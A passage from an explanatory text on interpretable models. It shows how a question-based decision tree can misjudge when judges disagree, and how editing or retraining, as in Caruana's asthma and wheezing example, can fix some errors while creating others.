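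A reader can still misjudge such a tree, because its questions can mean different things to different judges. One judge answered "yes" to a question in 199 of 5,243 cases, while another answered "yes" to the same question in 2,156 of them. A tree built for the first judge was right only 47.9% of the time when the second judge answered the same questions.

### What editing can break

Any edit that fixes some decisions can break others. When Gao and colleagues added a round of new questions based on the tree's errors, the revised tree corrected 975 wrong decisions but got 701 wrong that had been right before, a net gain of 274. A team that checked only the mistakes it had set out to fix would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

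The exemption for children had a similar drawback. When the judge treated the whole advertising rule as one question, it caught all 18 violations in a sample of 65 advertisements but also flagged 24 advertisements that complied. When it treated the rule as two questions, it wrongly flagged only five but missed three violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to flag an advertisement that complies.

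Removing a rule because it looks odd is even riskier, since the rule may be true. Gao and colleagues reviewed 122 answers that seemed to conflict with the definitions and confirmed only 83 as errors by the judge. If they had changed all 122 without checking, they would have trained the judge on some wrong answers.

Even a justified deletion may fail if developers then retrain the model. A linear model shows how wheezing could take over from asthma, as Caruana warned. If asthma has the weight *a* and wheezing the weight *b*, retraining without asthma changes the weight of wheezing to

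b + ar

where *r* is the slope of the line that best predicts asthma from wheezing. Suppose that *a* is −0.3, *b* is +0.1 and *r* is 0.6. The new weight is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so wheezing, which used to raise the predicted risk, now lowers it. The odd rule about asthma has gone, but part of its effect remains under another name. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining, as Caruana and colleagues suggested, leaves the weight of wheezing at +0.1. Anyone who does retrain should reread the whole model afterwards, and not only the line they deleted.
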